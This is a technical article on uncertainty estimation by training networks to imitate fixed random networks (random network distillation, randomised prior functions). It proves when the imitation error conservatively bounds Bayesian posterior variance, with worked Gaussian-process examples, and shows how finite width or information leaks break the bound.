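# Conservativeness guarantees for uncertainty estimated by fitting networks to random priors

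## How a random network yields an uncertainty estimate

A neural network trained on a finite set of examples returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a number that indicates how well the data support it. One method uses two networks that are not trained on the task itself. The first has random weights that stay fixed, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs at the training inputs. The uncertainty estimate at a new input is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be small near the training data and larger far from them.

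In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain assumptions, the average of this error over random draws of the first network is never smaller than the uncertainty of a particular hypothetical Bayesian. The usefulness of the result depends on exactly how the two quantities it compares are defined.

### Lack of data and noise

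A prediction can be uncertain because the process that generates the data is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there are too few data to determine that process (epistemic uncertainty). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, distinguishes the two by noting that someone who knew the exact probability of every label at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several labels remained possible. More data of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

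*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. If one starts by believing that every bias is equally likely, the variance of one's belief about the coin's bias is about 0.019 after ten flips and about 0.00025 after a thousand. The variance of the next flip, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is 0.25 in both cases. The paper is about agents that explore, for which only the uncertainty in beliefs matters, because an agent drawn to noise would keep flipping the coin forever.

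*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the machine-learning literature has given both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" several conflicting definitions. The guarantee of Ciosek and colleagues concerns only the posterior variance defined below, which is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Underestimating this quantity is especially harmful in a system that hands over control when it is unsure. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two ways for a human to supervise a robot. Either the human watches constantly and steps in, which is a heavy burden, or the robot requests help, typically when some estimate of novelty or uncertainty is high. Suppose a request takes 1 unit of the supervisor's time and a failure is as bad as losing 100 units. The robot should then ask for help whenever the chance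 of failure exceeds 1%. If the true chance is 5% but the estimate is 0.5%, the robot carries on and loses 5 units on average, 4 more than a request would have taken. If the true chance is 0.5% but the estimate is 5%, the robot makes a request that takes 1 unit, which is half a unit more than it would have lost on average by carrying on.

That imbalance comes from the consequences of failure, so it isn't universal. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can undo it, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable before an irreversible step. Timing makes underestimates worse. In long manipulation tasks, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a robot's behaviour often looks plausible until accumulated errors have made a safe recovery impossible, and a better estimate after that point is of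 little use.

A useful uncertainty estimate must do more than avoid underestimation. A detector that reported maximal uncertainty everywhere would never underestimate it, but a robot relying on that detector would never act. Ciosek and colleagues therefore pair their lower bound with a concentration result, which shows that the estimate shrinks to zero on the data distribution as training data grow.

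### Posterior variance and Gaussian processes

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might have generated the data. Reweighting those functions by how well they fit the observed data gives the posterior. The posterior variance at a test input $x_*$ is the variance of the functions' values at $x_*$ under the posterior. It measures uncertainty about the function itself and doesn't include noise in a future label.

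This quantity is usually intractable for neural networks but tractable for Gaussian processes. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, define a Gaussian process (GP) as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The variables here are the values $f(x)$ of an unknown function, one for each possible input $x$. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ completely determine the process. The kernel gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. A high covariance means that observing the function at one input reveals a lot about its value at the other.

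Write $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the training inputs and $y$ for the vector of their labels. Let $K$ be the $N\times N$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, let $k_*$ be the vector with entries $k(x_i,x_*)$, and let $\sigma_n^2$ be the variance of the noise on the labels. The posterior at $x_*$ is then Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

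The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data. The second, which is never negative, is how much the training inputs reduce that uncertainty. For noise-free observations, $\sigma_n^2=0$.

For example, with one noise-free training point and the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\tfrac12|x-x'|^2)$, the formula gives a posterior variance of 0.22 at distance 0.5 from the point, 0.63 at distance 1, and 0.98 at distance 2, which is close to the prior variance of 1 that this kernel gives everywhere. If the label has noise of variance 0.25, the posterior variance rises from 0.22 to 0.38 at distance 0.5, and from 0 to 0.20 at the training input.

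The posterior variance does not depend on the labels $y$, which appear only in the formula for the mean. In the noise-free example, the posterior mean at distance 0.5 is about 0.09 for a label of 0.1 and about 88 for a label of 100, while the variance is 0.22 in both cases. Rasmussen and Williams note that this independence from the labels is a property of the Gaussian distribution that other priors do not generally share. It also holds only if the kernel is chosen in advance. People often tune the kernel's settings on the labels, which makes the variance depend indirectly on the labels.

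With a fixed kernel, one can compute the posterior variance at every input before collecting any labels. A procedure that ignores labels might therefore be able to match it.

### Why a wide random network resembles a Gaussian process

Drawing a network's weights at random also draws a function at random, so any distribution over weights can serve as a prior over functions. If the network is very wide, this prior is close to a GP. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. Each output of a fully connected network is a bias plus a weighted sum over the units of the last hidden layer. With random weights and enough width in the layers below, the terms of that sum are independent and identically distributed. The central limit theorem makes a sum of many such terms nearly Gaussian, and the same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of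 inputs, as the definition of a GP requires.

Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks. The covariance of the resulting process is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which depends on the network's depth and nonlinearity and on the variances of its weights and biases. An engineer who chooses an architecture and an initialisation scheme therefore also chooses a prior, even if unintentionally.

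The equivalence applies to networks at initialisation, before training. Different outputs of the same very wide network behave as independent draws from the GP, even though they share all their hidden layers. The equivalence is exact only at infinite width, but *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews et al., 2018) found that finite networks of the kind used in the literature may come very close to it.

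### The procedure

A random target, or prior network, has randomly drawn weights and is never trained, so it is one draw from the prior. A predictor is a network trained to reproduce a random target's outputs at the training inputs. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw $B$ random targets $f_1,\dots,f_B$ independently, each with $M$ outputs, and freeze their weights.
2. Run every target on the training inputs. This produces $B$ artificial data sets, each pairing the real inputs $x_i$ with made-up labels $f_b(x_i)$.
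3. For each target, train a predictor $h_b$ by gradient descent to minimise $\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_b(x_i)-f_b(x_i)\rVert^2$.
4. At a new input $x_*$, run all the targets and predictors and average their squared differences:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x_*)=\frac{1}{BM}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(h_{b,m}(x_*)-f_{b,m}(x_*)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $h_{b,m}$ and $f_{b,m}$ are the $m$-th outputs of the $b$-th predictor and its target. The imitation error $\hat\sigma^2(x_*)$ is the uncertainty estimate. Suppose there are $B=2$ pairs with $M=3$ outputs each, and at some input the first target returns $(0.4, -1.1, 0.7)$ while its predictor returns $(0.1, -0.6, 0.7)$. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.25 and 0. If the second pair's squared differences are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.49, the six numbers sum to 1.00 and the estimate is their mean, about 0.17.

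The value of $\hat\sigma^2(x_*)$ depends on which targets were drawn. Its average over all possible draws is the expected imitation error, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x_*)]$. The guarantee is about this average, but anyone running the method sees only the value from one draw of the targets.

A network's failure to copy a random function can indicate a lack of data because the task can rule out some other explanations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a model class that cannot express the answer, and an optimiser that fails to find it. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty. A frozen random target removes the second because it always returns the same output for the same input. It also removes the third if the predictor's architecture can represent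 it. Practitioners often give both networks the same architecture; *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which describes a system for spotting impending robot failures, makes the predictor slightly larger to be safe. Poor optimisation can still cause error.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the other digit's share while keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of that digit the training set contained, the lower the predictor's error on unseen images of it. In principle, a predictor could match its target everywhere, for instance by arriving at the same weights, and the error would then vanish even at inputs far from any data. Ordinary gradient descent did not generalise that well in their test. One small experiment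 can't rule this out for every architecture, which is one reason to want a theorem.

None of the four steps uses the real labels $y$. A separate network, trained on those labels in the ordinary way, makes the prediction, and the imitation error measures how well the training inputs cover the new input. Suppose one team labels a set of dog photographs by breed and another labels the same set by weight. If both teams use the same random targets and the same training runs, they get the same uncertainty at every new photograph. Scrambling all the labels would ruin both teams' predictions but would not change the uncertainty estimate. Under a GP prior with a fixed kernel, the Bayesian posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels either, so ignoring them is not a defect in that setting. The procedure doesn't test whether random networks are a sensible prior for breeds or weights.

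Because of this separation, the method works with any network architecture and with standard supervised training, an advantage Ciosek and colleagues stress. It requires training $B$ extra networks and running $2B$ extra networks at every test input.

### Origins and a confusing name

Two methods based on this idea appeared in 2018. In June, Osband and colleagues proposed randomised prior functions, which train an ensemble of networks on noisy copies of the data and add to each member a fixed random network that training cannot change. The trained members agree where there are data and differ elsewhere because their random parts differ. They proved that the scheme reproduces exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, and offered it as a heuristic for deep networks. In October, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which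 uses the imitation error of a single random target with many outputs, the case $B=1$, as a novelty score. They rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching states with a high score, and their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with sparse rewards. They also connected the two methods. If every label in Osband's scheme is zero, the trainable part of each ensemble member has to learn the negative of its random part, and whatever it fails to cancel is the imitation error. Burda and colleagues drew this connection by analogy and did not prove a bound, but Ciosek and colleagues proved one in 2020.

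Both lines of work are still active. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) adds a fixed network to a trainable one, much as Osband did, and argues that the choice of fixed network is critical for calibration, although most practitioners use a randomly initialised one. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it had been unclear which uncertainties RND measures, and they give an answer for infinitely wide networks.

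The name "prior networks" also refers to an unrelated method. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Malinin and Gales used it for a classifier that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that their training includes examples from outside the data distribution, so that the network learns to return high uncertainty on them. Ciosek's prior networks are never trained, and the guarantee does not apply to the networks of Malinin and Gales.

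## Why the expected error cannot fall below the posterior variance

A predictor trained to imitate a random target can use only the target's values at the training inputs to predict its value at a new input. Given those values and the prior, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. A predictor with no other information about the target therefore can't have a lower expected squared error. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al.) makes this argument precise in a proof of a few lines.

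### An exact formula for the expected error

Consider one random target $f$ with a single output, and fix a test input $x_*$. Let $Z=(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N))$ be the target's values at the training inputs, which serve as the predictor's labels. Let $\mu_Z(x_*)$ and $\sigma_Z^2(x_*)$ be the mean and variance of $f(x_*)$ given $Z$. These are the posterior mean and posterior variance of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of random targets and who observes $Z$ without noise. If $h$ is the trained predictor, then

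$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x_*)-f(x_*))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma_Z^2(x_*)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x_*)-\mu_Z(x_*))^2\bigr].$$

The left side is the expected imitation error. The first term on the right is the posterior variance, averaged over the values $Z$ that a random target might take. The second term, the excess error, is the expected squared distance between the predictor and the posterior mean. It is never negative, so the expected imitation error is at least the average posterior variance.

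The proof has four steps.

1. Hold fixed both $Z$ and the predictor's own random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its training examples. Training then yields one definite value $h(x_*)$. The target's value $f(x_*)$ still varies, because many functions in the prior take the values $Z$ at the training inputs.
2. Measure both values from the posterior mean and expand the square. With $x_*$ left out of the notation, $(h-f)^2=(h-\mu_Z)^2+(f-\mu_Z)^2-2(h-\mu_Z)(f-\mu_Z)$.
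3. Average over the possible values of $f$. The first term is a constant. The second averages to $\sigma_Z^2$. In the third, $h-\mu_Z$ is a constant and $f-\mu_Z$ averages to zero, because $\mu_Z$ is the mean of $f$ given $Z$, so the whole term vanishes.
4. Average over $Z$ and over the predictor's random choices, which gives the identity.

The second term in step 3 needs no calculation. As the review *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) points out, the posterior variance is by definition the expected squared difference between the posterior mean and a function drawn from the posterior. It is therefore an average prediction error and can be compared with the imitation error. The third term needs more care, because $f-\mu_Z$ might no longer average to zero if the predictor's random choices revealed anything about $f(x_*)$ that $Z$ does not.

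Ciosek and colleagues prove the identity in Lemma 1. It holds for any rule that turns training values into a prediction, regardless of the predictor's architecture or how well it was trained. A predictor that always returned 7 would satisfy it, with a large excess error. The number of targets doesn't matter either, because the estimate $\hat\sigma^2(x_*)$ averages $BM$ squared differences of this kind, and averaging more of them makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

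The identity also shows how the causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues listed affect the estimate. A shortage of data makes the posterior variance positive. A model class that can't express the target, or an optimiser that fails to find the best fit, can affect only the excess error, so it can make the estimate too high but can't push its expected value below the average posterior variance.

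### Average and strict conservativeness

The expected imitation error at $x_*$ is the same for any real labels $y$, because the procedure never uses them. The Bayesian's uncertainty may depend on the labels, so one can ask for two different guarantees.

Average conservativeness, which Ciosek and colleagues call "amortized", compares the expected imitation error with the posterior variance averaged over labels drawn from the prior:

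$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\sigma^2(x_*)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[\sigma_Z^2(x_*)\bigr].$$

Strict conservativeness compares it with the posterior variance for the data set at hand, whatever its labels:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\sigma^2(x_*)\bigr]\;\ge\;\sigma_y^2(x_*)\quad\text{for every }y.$$

The identity yields the average version of the bound even for non-Gaussian priors, but the expected imitation error can still be lower than the posterior variance for some label sets. Suppose that under some prior, half of the possible label sets leave a posterior variance of 0.1 and the other half leave 0.9. The expected imitation error may then be as low as the average, 0.5, which is too low for the label sets that leave 0.9.

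For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel this can't happen, because the posterior variance is the same for every set of labels. So one can replace $\mathbb{E}_Z[\sigma_Z^2(x_*)]$ with the posterior variance $\sigma^2(x_*)$ for the actual data set:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\sigma^2(x_*)\bigr]=\sigma^2(x_*)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x_*)-\mu_Z(x_*))^2\bigr]\;\ge\;\sigma^2(x_*).$$

This bound is Proposition 1 of Ciosek and colleagues, and the replacement is the only step that requires a GP. The expected error equals the posterior variance exactly when the predictor outputs the posterior mean for essentially every target. Even under the strict version, an estimate from a few targets can fall below the bound.

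### One training point

Suppose there is one training input $x_1$. The prior is a GP with mean zero and variance 1 at both $x_1$ and $x_*$, and the correlation between the two values is 0.8. If the target takes the value $z$ at $x_1$, the posterior mean at $x_*$ is $0.8z$ and the posterior variance is $1-0.8^2=0.36$. Suppose the predictor outputs $az$ at $x_*$ for some fixed number $a$. Since $z^2$ has mean 1, the predictor's expected squared error exceeds the posterior variance by $(a-0.8)^2$.

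| Predictor's output at $x_*$ | Posterior variance | Excess error | Expected imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8z$ | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| $z$ | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| $0.5z$ | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| $0$ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

One can check these numbers without the identity, since the average of $(az-f(x_*))^2$ is $a^2-1.6a+1$, which is smallest at $a=0.8$. The predictor in the last row does not use the data, and its expected error equals the prior variance.

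The lower bound, 0.36 here, depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the function's values at the two inputs. Without noise and with a prior variance of 1, the bound is $1-\rho^2$. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, describe each isolated training input as making a "dent" in the posterior variance, shaped like the squared kernel.

Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* has the same decomposition, for a "student" GP that learns from data generated by a "teacher" GP with a different kernel. The student's expected error is the teacher's posterior variance plus the expected squared distance between the two posterior means. In the example, a student that assumes a correlation of 1 outputs $z$ and computes a posterior variance of 0, but its expected error is 0.40. A student that assumes a correlation of 0.5 outputs $0.5z$ and computes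 a posterior variance of 0.75, and its expected error is 0.45.

A model's own error bar can be too low or too high when its kernel is wrong. The imitation error instead compares the predictor's outputs with the target's actual values, so a predictor with bad assumptions has a larger error. This protects the uncertainty estimate against a poor predictor, but not against an unsuitable prior.

The excess error can also make the estimate rise as data arrive. Suppose the true correlation is only 0.3 and the predictor still outputs $z$. With no data, a predictor that outputs 0 has an expected error of 1. After one training point, the posterior variance falls to 0.91, but the excess error is $(1-0.3)^2=0.49$, so the expected imitation error rises to 1.40. Sollich found similar peaks in larger simulations with ten binary inputs, noisy teachers and students that assumed too little noise, where the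 error rose and fell up to three times as the training set grew. The lower bound still holds in these cases, but a rising imitation error does not necessarily mean that Bayesian uncertainty is rising.

### What the proof assumes

The identity requires the target's values to have finite variance under the prior. Networks with Gaussian weights and the usual activation functions satisfy this. If the output weights came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a variance, there would be no finite quantity to bound.

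The outputs of each target must also be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Standard initialisation meets this condition because it treats all output units alike. All $M$ outputs then have the same expected posterior variance, so the average over outputs equals the value for each one. If a designer instead rescaled two outputs so that one had a posterior variance of 1.9 and the other 0.1, the average could be as low as 1.0, which is far too low for the first output. When a predictor learns several outputs together, it sees the training values of all of them, so $Z$ must contain all those values.

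The bound holds at each fixed $x_*$, but may not hold if the choice of $x_*$ depends on the target's value there. For example, a planner that searches for the input with the lowest imitation error will tend to pick one where the predictor happened to be right. Suppose there is a single target with one output, and ten inputs so far from the data and from each other that the posterior variance at each is 1. Even if the predictor outputs the posterior mean everywhere, the lowest of the ten squared errors averages about 0.025.

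### The predictor must not know more than the Bayesian

The condition that is easiest to miss concerns information. The predictor may know the target only through $Z$, its values at the training inputs.

Reusing a random seed can break this guarantee. If the two networks have the same architecture and are initialised from the same seed, they start with identical weights. The training loss is then zero at the first step, gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged, and the imitation error is zero at every input, however far from the data. In the one-point example, the posterior variance would still be 0.36. If the mistake affected half of the pairs and every other predictor output the posterior mean, the expected estimate would be 0.18, which looks plausible but is half of what it should be. A training loss of exactly zero before training begins is a warning sign of this mistake.

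Sharing only some of the weights can have the same effect. Suppose a programmer copies the target's hidden layers into the predictor, freezes them and trains only the final layer. If the last hidden layer has 100 units and there is no bias, each training value gives one linear equation in 100 unknown weights. A hundred independent equations determine those weights, so the imitation error is zero everywhere, even though a Bayesian who had not seen the hidden layers could still be uncertain.

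Training the predictor on the target's values at the test inputs also leaks information, even if the two share no weights. A team might do this because a random target can label any input. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled photographs and a million unlabelled ones, and trains its predictors on all of them. The imitation error would then tend to be low on anything resembling the million photographs, even though the network that makes the team's real predictions has learned from only the 1,000 labelled ones.

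There is a version of the inequality that covers all these cases. Let $S$ stand for everything the predictor has learned about the target besides $Z$. Repeating the proof with both held fixed gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x_*)-f(x_*))^2\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(x_*)\mid Z,S)\bigr].$$

The imitation error is conservative relative to a Bayesian who knows as much about the target as the predictor does. When $S$ contains the target's weights, that Bayesian has no uncertainty, so the bound is zero. In the photograph example, the bound is the uncertainty of someone with more than a million labels.

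The two networks can share some things without revealing anything about a particular target. They may have the same architecture and initialisation scheme, because these describe the prior and not the draw from it. They may also share preprocessing. Burda and colleagues shifted and rescaled the observations in the same way for both networks, using statistics collected from the observations. These statistics carry no information about the target's random weights.

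Zanger and colleagues build a target from the predictor's own initial weights. Their target at an input is the gradient of the predictor's initial output with respect to its weights, multiplied by a vector of independently drawn random numbers, with the entries for the last layer set to zero. They argue that, in the limit of infinite width, this target is independent of the predictor's initial function, so knowing that function does not help to predict the target. At finite width the two functions are still uncorrelated, but the initial weights determine which gradients the target combines. The predictor's starting point may therefore help to predict the target, and the exact comparison with a Bayesian who knows only $Z$ is no longer guaranteed.

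### Random initialisation and early stopping

Initial weights that are independent of the target can't lower the predictor's expected error below the bound. Suppose the predictor in the one-point example outputs $0.8z+e$, where $e$ comes from its random initial weights and has mean zero. This adds the variance of $e$ to the expected imitation error, so a standard deviation of 0.3 raises that error from 0.36 to 0.45.

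One can calculate this leftover part for very wide networks. Zanger and colleagues show that a trained predictor still carries a transformed copy of its initial function, and that the randomness of both the predictor and the target contributes to the variance of the error. Suppose the predictor's initial function $u_0$ has the same distribution as the target, and training carries over 0.8 of any correction at $x_1$ to $x_*$. The predictor then leaves a remainder of $u_0(x_*)-0.8\,u_0(x_1)$ at the test input, which has a variance of 0.36. The target contributes the same amount, so the expected imitation error is 0.72, twice the posterior variance. The estimate is still conservative but considerably too high.

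The predictors can also all start from the same weights, provided those weights are independent of the targets. Whatever remains of the initial output after training is then the same fixed offset for every predictor, and its square adds to the excess error. A predictor whose initial output is zero everywhere has no such offset.

Early stopping can't take the expected error below the posterior variance either, because a partly trained predictor is still a function of $Z$ and its own random choices. Suppose the predictor starts with zero output and full training would bring it to $z$ at the test input. In a very wide network, its output there moves steadily from 0 towards $z$. The expected error starts at 1.00, falls to 0.45 when the output is $0.5z$, reaches its minimum at $0.8z$, where it equals the posterior variance of 0.36, and then rises to 0.40 at full training.

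The stopping rule must also satisfy the information condition. The comparison remains fair if the rule uses the imitation error at some of the training inputs, because the Bayesian has also seen the target's values there. Stopping when the error at the test inputs is lowest violates the condition, because it lets the target's values at those inputs influence the predictor even though they never enter the training loss.

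### Could a strong optimiser copy the target?

Burda and colleagues themselves raised the objection that a sufficiently powerful optimiser might copy the target everywhere. Their experiment on handwritten digits tested only ordinary gradient descent, so it does not show what a better optimiser might do.

The target's weights minimise the training loss, but so do the weights of any other network that agrees with the target at the training inputs and differs elsewhere. The loss is zero for all of them, so a better optimiser still can't identify the target from the loss. In the one-point example, suppose the predictor is trained on $z=1$. The targets consistent with that value have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 at the test input, so 95% of them lie between about −0.4 and 2.0. All of these targets produce the same training data, so the predictor can't adjust its output to match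 each one.

A predictor may still come close to a particular target by luck. One that always output 1.4 when $z=1$ would be within 0.1 of the target about 8% of the time. But its expected squared error over all the targets consistent with that value would be $0.36+0.6^2=0.72$, twice that of the posterior mean. A preference for simple or smooth functions can't reduce the expected error below the posterior variance, because the posterior already reflects everything the prior implies about which functions are likely. At best, such a preference brings the predictor closer to the posterior mean.

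A predictor could copy the target perfectly from $Z$ alone only if both terms of the identity were zero. The training values would then determine the target at the test input, so a Bayesian with the same prior would also be certain of its value, and an uncertainty estimate of zero would be correct. If errors are near zero for many independent targets at an input where the GP posterior variance is large, either the predictor has received extra information or the targets aren't draws from that GP. A better optimiser can't explain such errors. Targets drawn from a finite network can produce them because enough training values may determine all of the network's weights, while the posterior variance of the GP that approximates it can remain positive.

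## What is lost when the random targets are not Gaussian processes

When the targets are not drawn from a Gaussian process, average conservativeness still holds but strict conservativeness generally does not, because the posterior variance then depends on the labels.

### A target with an unknown scale

Suppose each random target is a draw from a GP with variance 1, multiplied by either 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. As before, there is one training input, and the correlation between the function's values there and at the test input is 0.8. The posterior variance at the test input is then 0.09 given a scale of 0.5 and 1.44 given a scale of 2, and the average is 0.765.

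The best prediction at the test input is $0.8z$ for either scale, so an ideal predictor doesn't need to know the scale. Its expected imitation error is exactly 0.765. But a Bayesian with this prior can learn about the scale from the real label, since a label of 2 is four standard deviations from zero under the smaller scale and one under the larger.

| Real label | Probability of the larger scale | Posterior variance | Expected imitation error |
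|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.765 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.48 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.93 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 1.44 | 0.765 |

The estimate is too low whenever the label is further than 0.86 from zero, which happens for about 38% of labels drawn from this prior. More training points make this worse, because the scale can be inferred almost with certainty from many labels. The ideal predictor's expected error is then only 53% of the posterior variance for the half of data sets drawn at the larger scale, and 8.5 times the posterior variance for the other half.

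Drawing more targets doesn't help, because the average only gets closer to 0.765. Using the real labels to discard targets with the wrong scale would give the right answer here, but the uncertainty estimate would then depend on the labels.

### A finite network has a random kernel

A network of finite width is a prior of the same kind. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the output of the $j$-th of $n$ units in the last hidden layer. If the last-layer weights and bias are Gaussian, with variances $C_W/n$ and $C_b$, and the hidden weights are held fixed, then the network's output is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. It is therefore exactly a GP, with kernel

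$$\hat k(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x').$$

*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma and builds its proofs on it. Random hidden weights give a random kernel, so the network is a mixture of GPs. The scale example had two possible kernels, but this mixture has a continuous range of them, which differ in their correlations as well as their scale.

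One can calculate how much the scale varies for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. With no biases, the standard initialisation for such networks and one hidden layer of width $n$, the kernel's value at a single input has a relative variance of $5/n$. The relative standard deviation is 22% at width 100, 7% at width 1,000 and 2% at width 10,000. With $L$ hidden layers of equal width, the relative variance is $(1+5/n)^L-1$, so ten layers of width 100 give a relative standard deviation of 79%. A deep, narrow target is therefore much further from a GP than a shallow one of the same width. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the depth-to-width ratio affects the convergence, and proves explicit bounds for networks with non-Gaussian weights. Such networks are not mixtures of GPs even when the hidden layers are fixed.

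How much the random scale matters depends on whether it can be inferred from the labels. Labels at $N$ roughly independent inputs determine a variance to within a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/N}$. Detecting the variation in scale at width $n$ therefore takes more than about $0.4n$ labels, or about 400 at width 1,000, where the variation is 7%. With more labels than that, if only the scale varied, the posterior variance at width 1,000 for a typical large data set would differ from its average by about 7%, a mild failure of strict conservativeness. But the scale is not the only thing that varies, and the number of training points needed is already comparable with the width.

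### How fast the gap closes with width

Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, compare known convergence rates and add a new one. Many of these results use the Wasserstein distance, which measures the typical difference between draws from two distributions when the draws are paired as closely as possible. For a network with one hidden layer of width $n$, evaluated at $N$ inputs, Wiederhold et al. bound this distance by a constant times $\sqrt{N/n}$, so the bound is informative only if the width grows faster than the number of inputs. With a width of 1,000 and a million inputs, the bound is about 32 times the constant.

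Measuring the error per input removes the growth with $N$. This makes it possible to bound the largest gap between the network and its GP over a whole region of inputs, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but the proof requires a polynomial activation function. With an activation of degree 3 and ten input variables, both the network and its limiting GP are polynomials with at most 286 coefficients. A few hundred values at well-chosen inputs then determine either of them everywhere, and even the GP's posterior variance falls to zero. For activations whose kernels do not have this limited rank, the authors expect their method to give a slower rate that worsens with the input dimension.

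Favaro and colleagues show that the gap at a single input shrinks as $1/n$ and that no faster rate is possible. This is faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ fluctuations of the random kernel because kernels that are too large and too small partly cancel in the average. For several inputs they prove a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that grows as the number of inputs times the number of outputs, all raised to the power 65/24. Doubling the number of inputs would therefore require a network about 43 times as wide to keep the same bound, though they say the exponent is an artefact of their technique.

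The bounds that grow with $N$ are all upper bounds, so they allow a large gap when there are more inputs than hidden units but do not prove that one occurs. Experiments also leave this question open. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) measured the distance for widths from 2 to 256, but with networks trained on a single point. Zanger and colleagues used ten training points to compare RND with ensembles.

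### The order of limits

The GP approximation keeps the number of inputs fixed as the network's width grows. In practice, engineers fix the width and keep collecting data, and these two limits can lead to opposite conclusions.

Two priors can be almost identical as distributions and still have very different posterior variances. For example, we can take each draw from the GP in the one-point example and replace the digits of $f(x_1)$ from the tenth decimal place onwards with digits that encode $f(x_*)$. This changes each target by about a billionth at most. But a Bayesian who observes $f(x_1)$ exactly can read off $f(x_*)$, so the posterior variance drops from 0.36 to 0. A little observation noise would hide the digits, but imitation training uses the target's exact outputs.

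The finite number of parameters in a real network has an effect similar to encoding its values in distant decimals. Consider a target with a single cosine unit, $f(x)=\sqrt2\cos(wx+b)$, where $w$ is standard normal and $b$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Its covariance is exactly the squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-\tfrac12|x-x'|^2)$. A network that sums $n$ independent units of this kind and divides by $\sqrt n$ approaches the GP with that kernel as $n$ grows.

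Now suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A trigonometric identity gives

$$f(0)+f(0.2)=2\cos(0.1\,w)\,f(0.1),$$

so the three values reveal the frequency, except in the practically impossible case that $|w|$ exceeds 31. The phase follows from the first two values. A Bayesian who knows that the target is a single cosine therefore has a posterior variance of 0 at every input. At $x=10$, far from the data, the GP with the same kernel and the same three inputs has a posterior variance of 1.00.

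Prony's method, a classical technique for splitting a signal into waves, can recover a network with $n$ such units from its values at $4n$ equally spaced inputs, given exact arithmetic. A wide enough target behaves like a GP on any fixed set of inputs, but as long as its width is finite, its values at enough inputs determine it completely.

When that happens, average conservativeness still holds, because the posterior under the finite-network prior also has zero variance. But the imitation error is no longer tied to the posterior variance of the GP that approximates the network, and it can be zero at inputs where that variance is still equal to the prior variance.

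### How many observations determine a target

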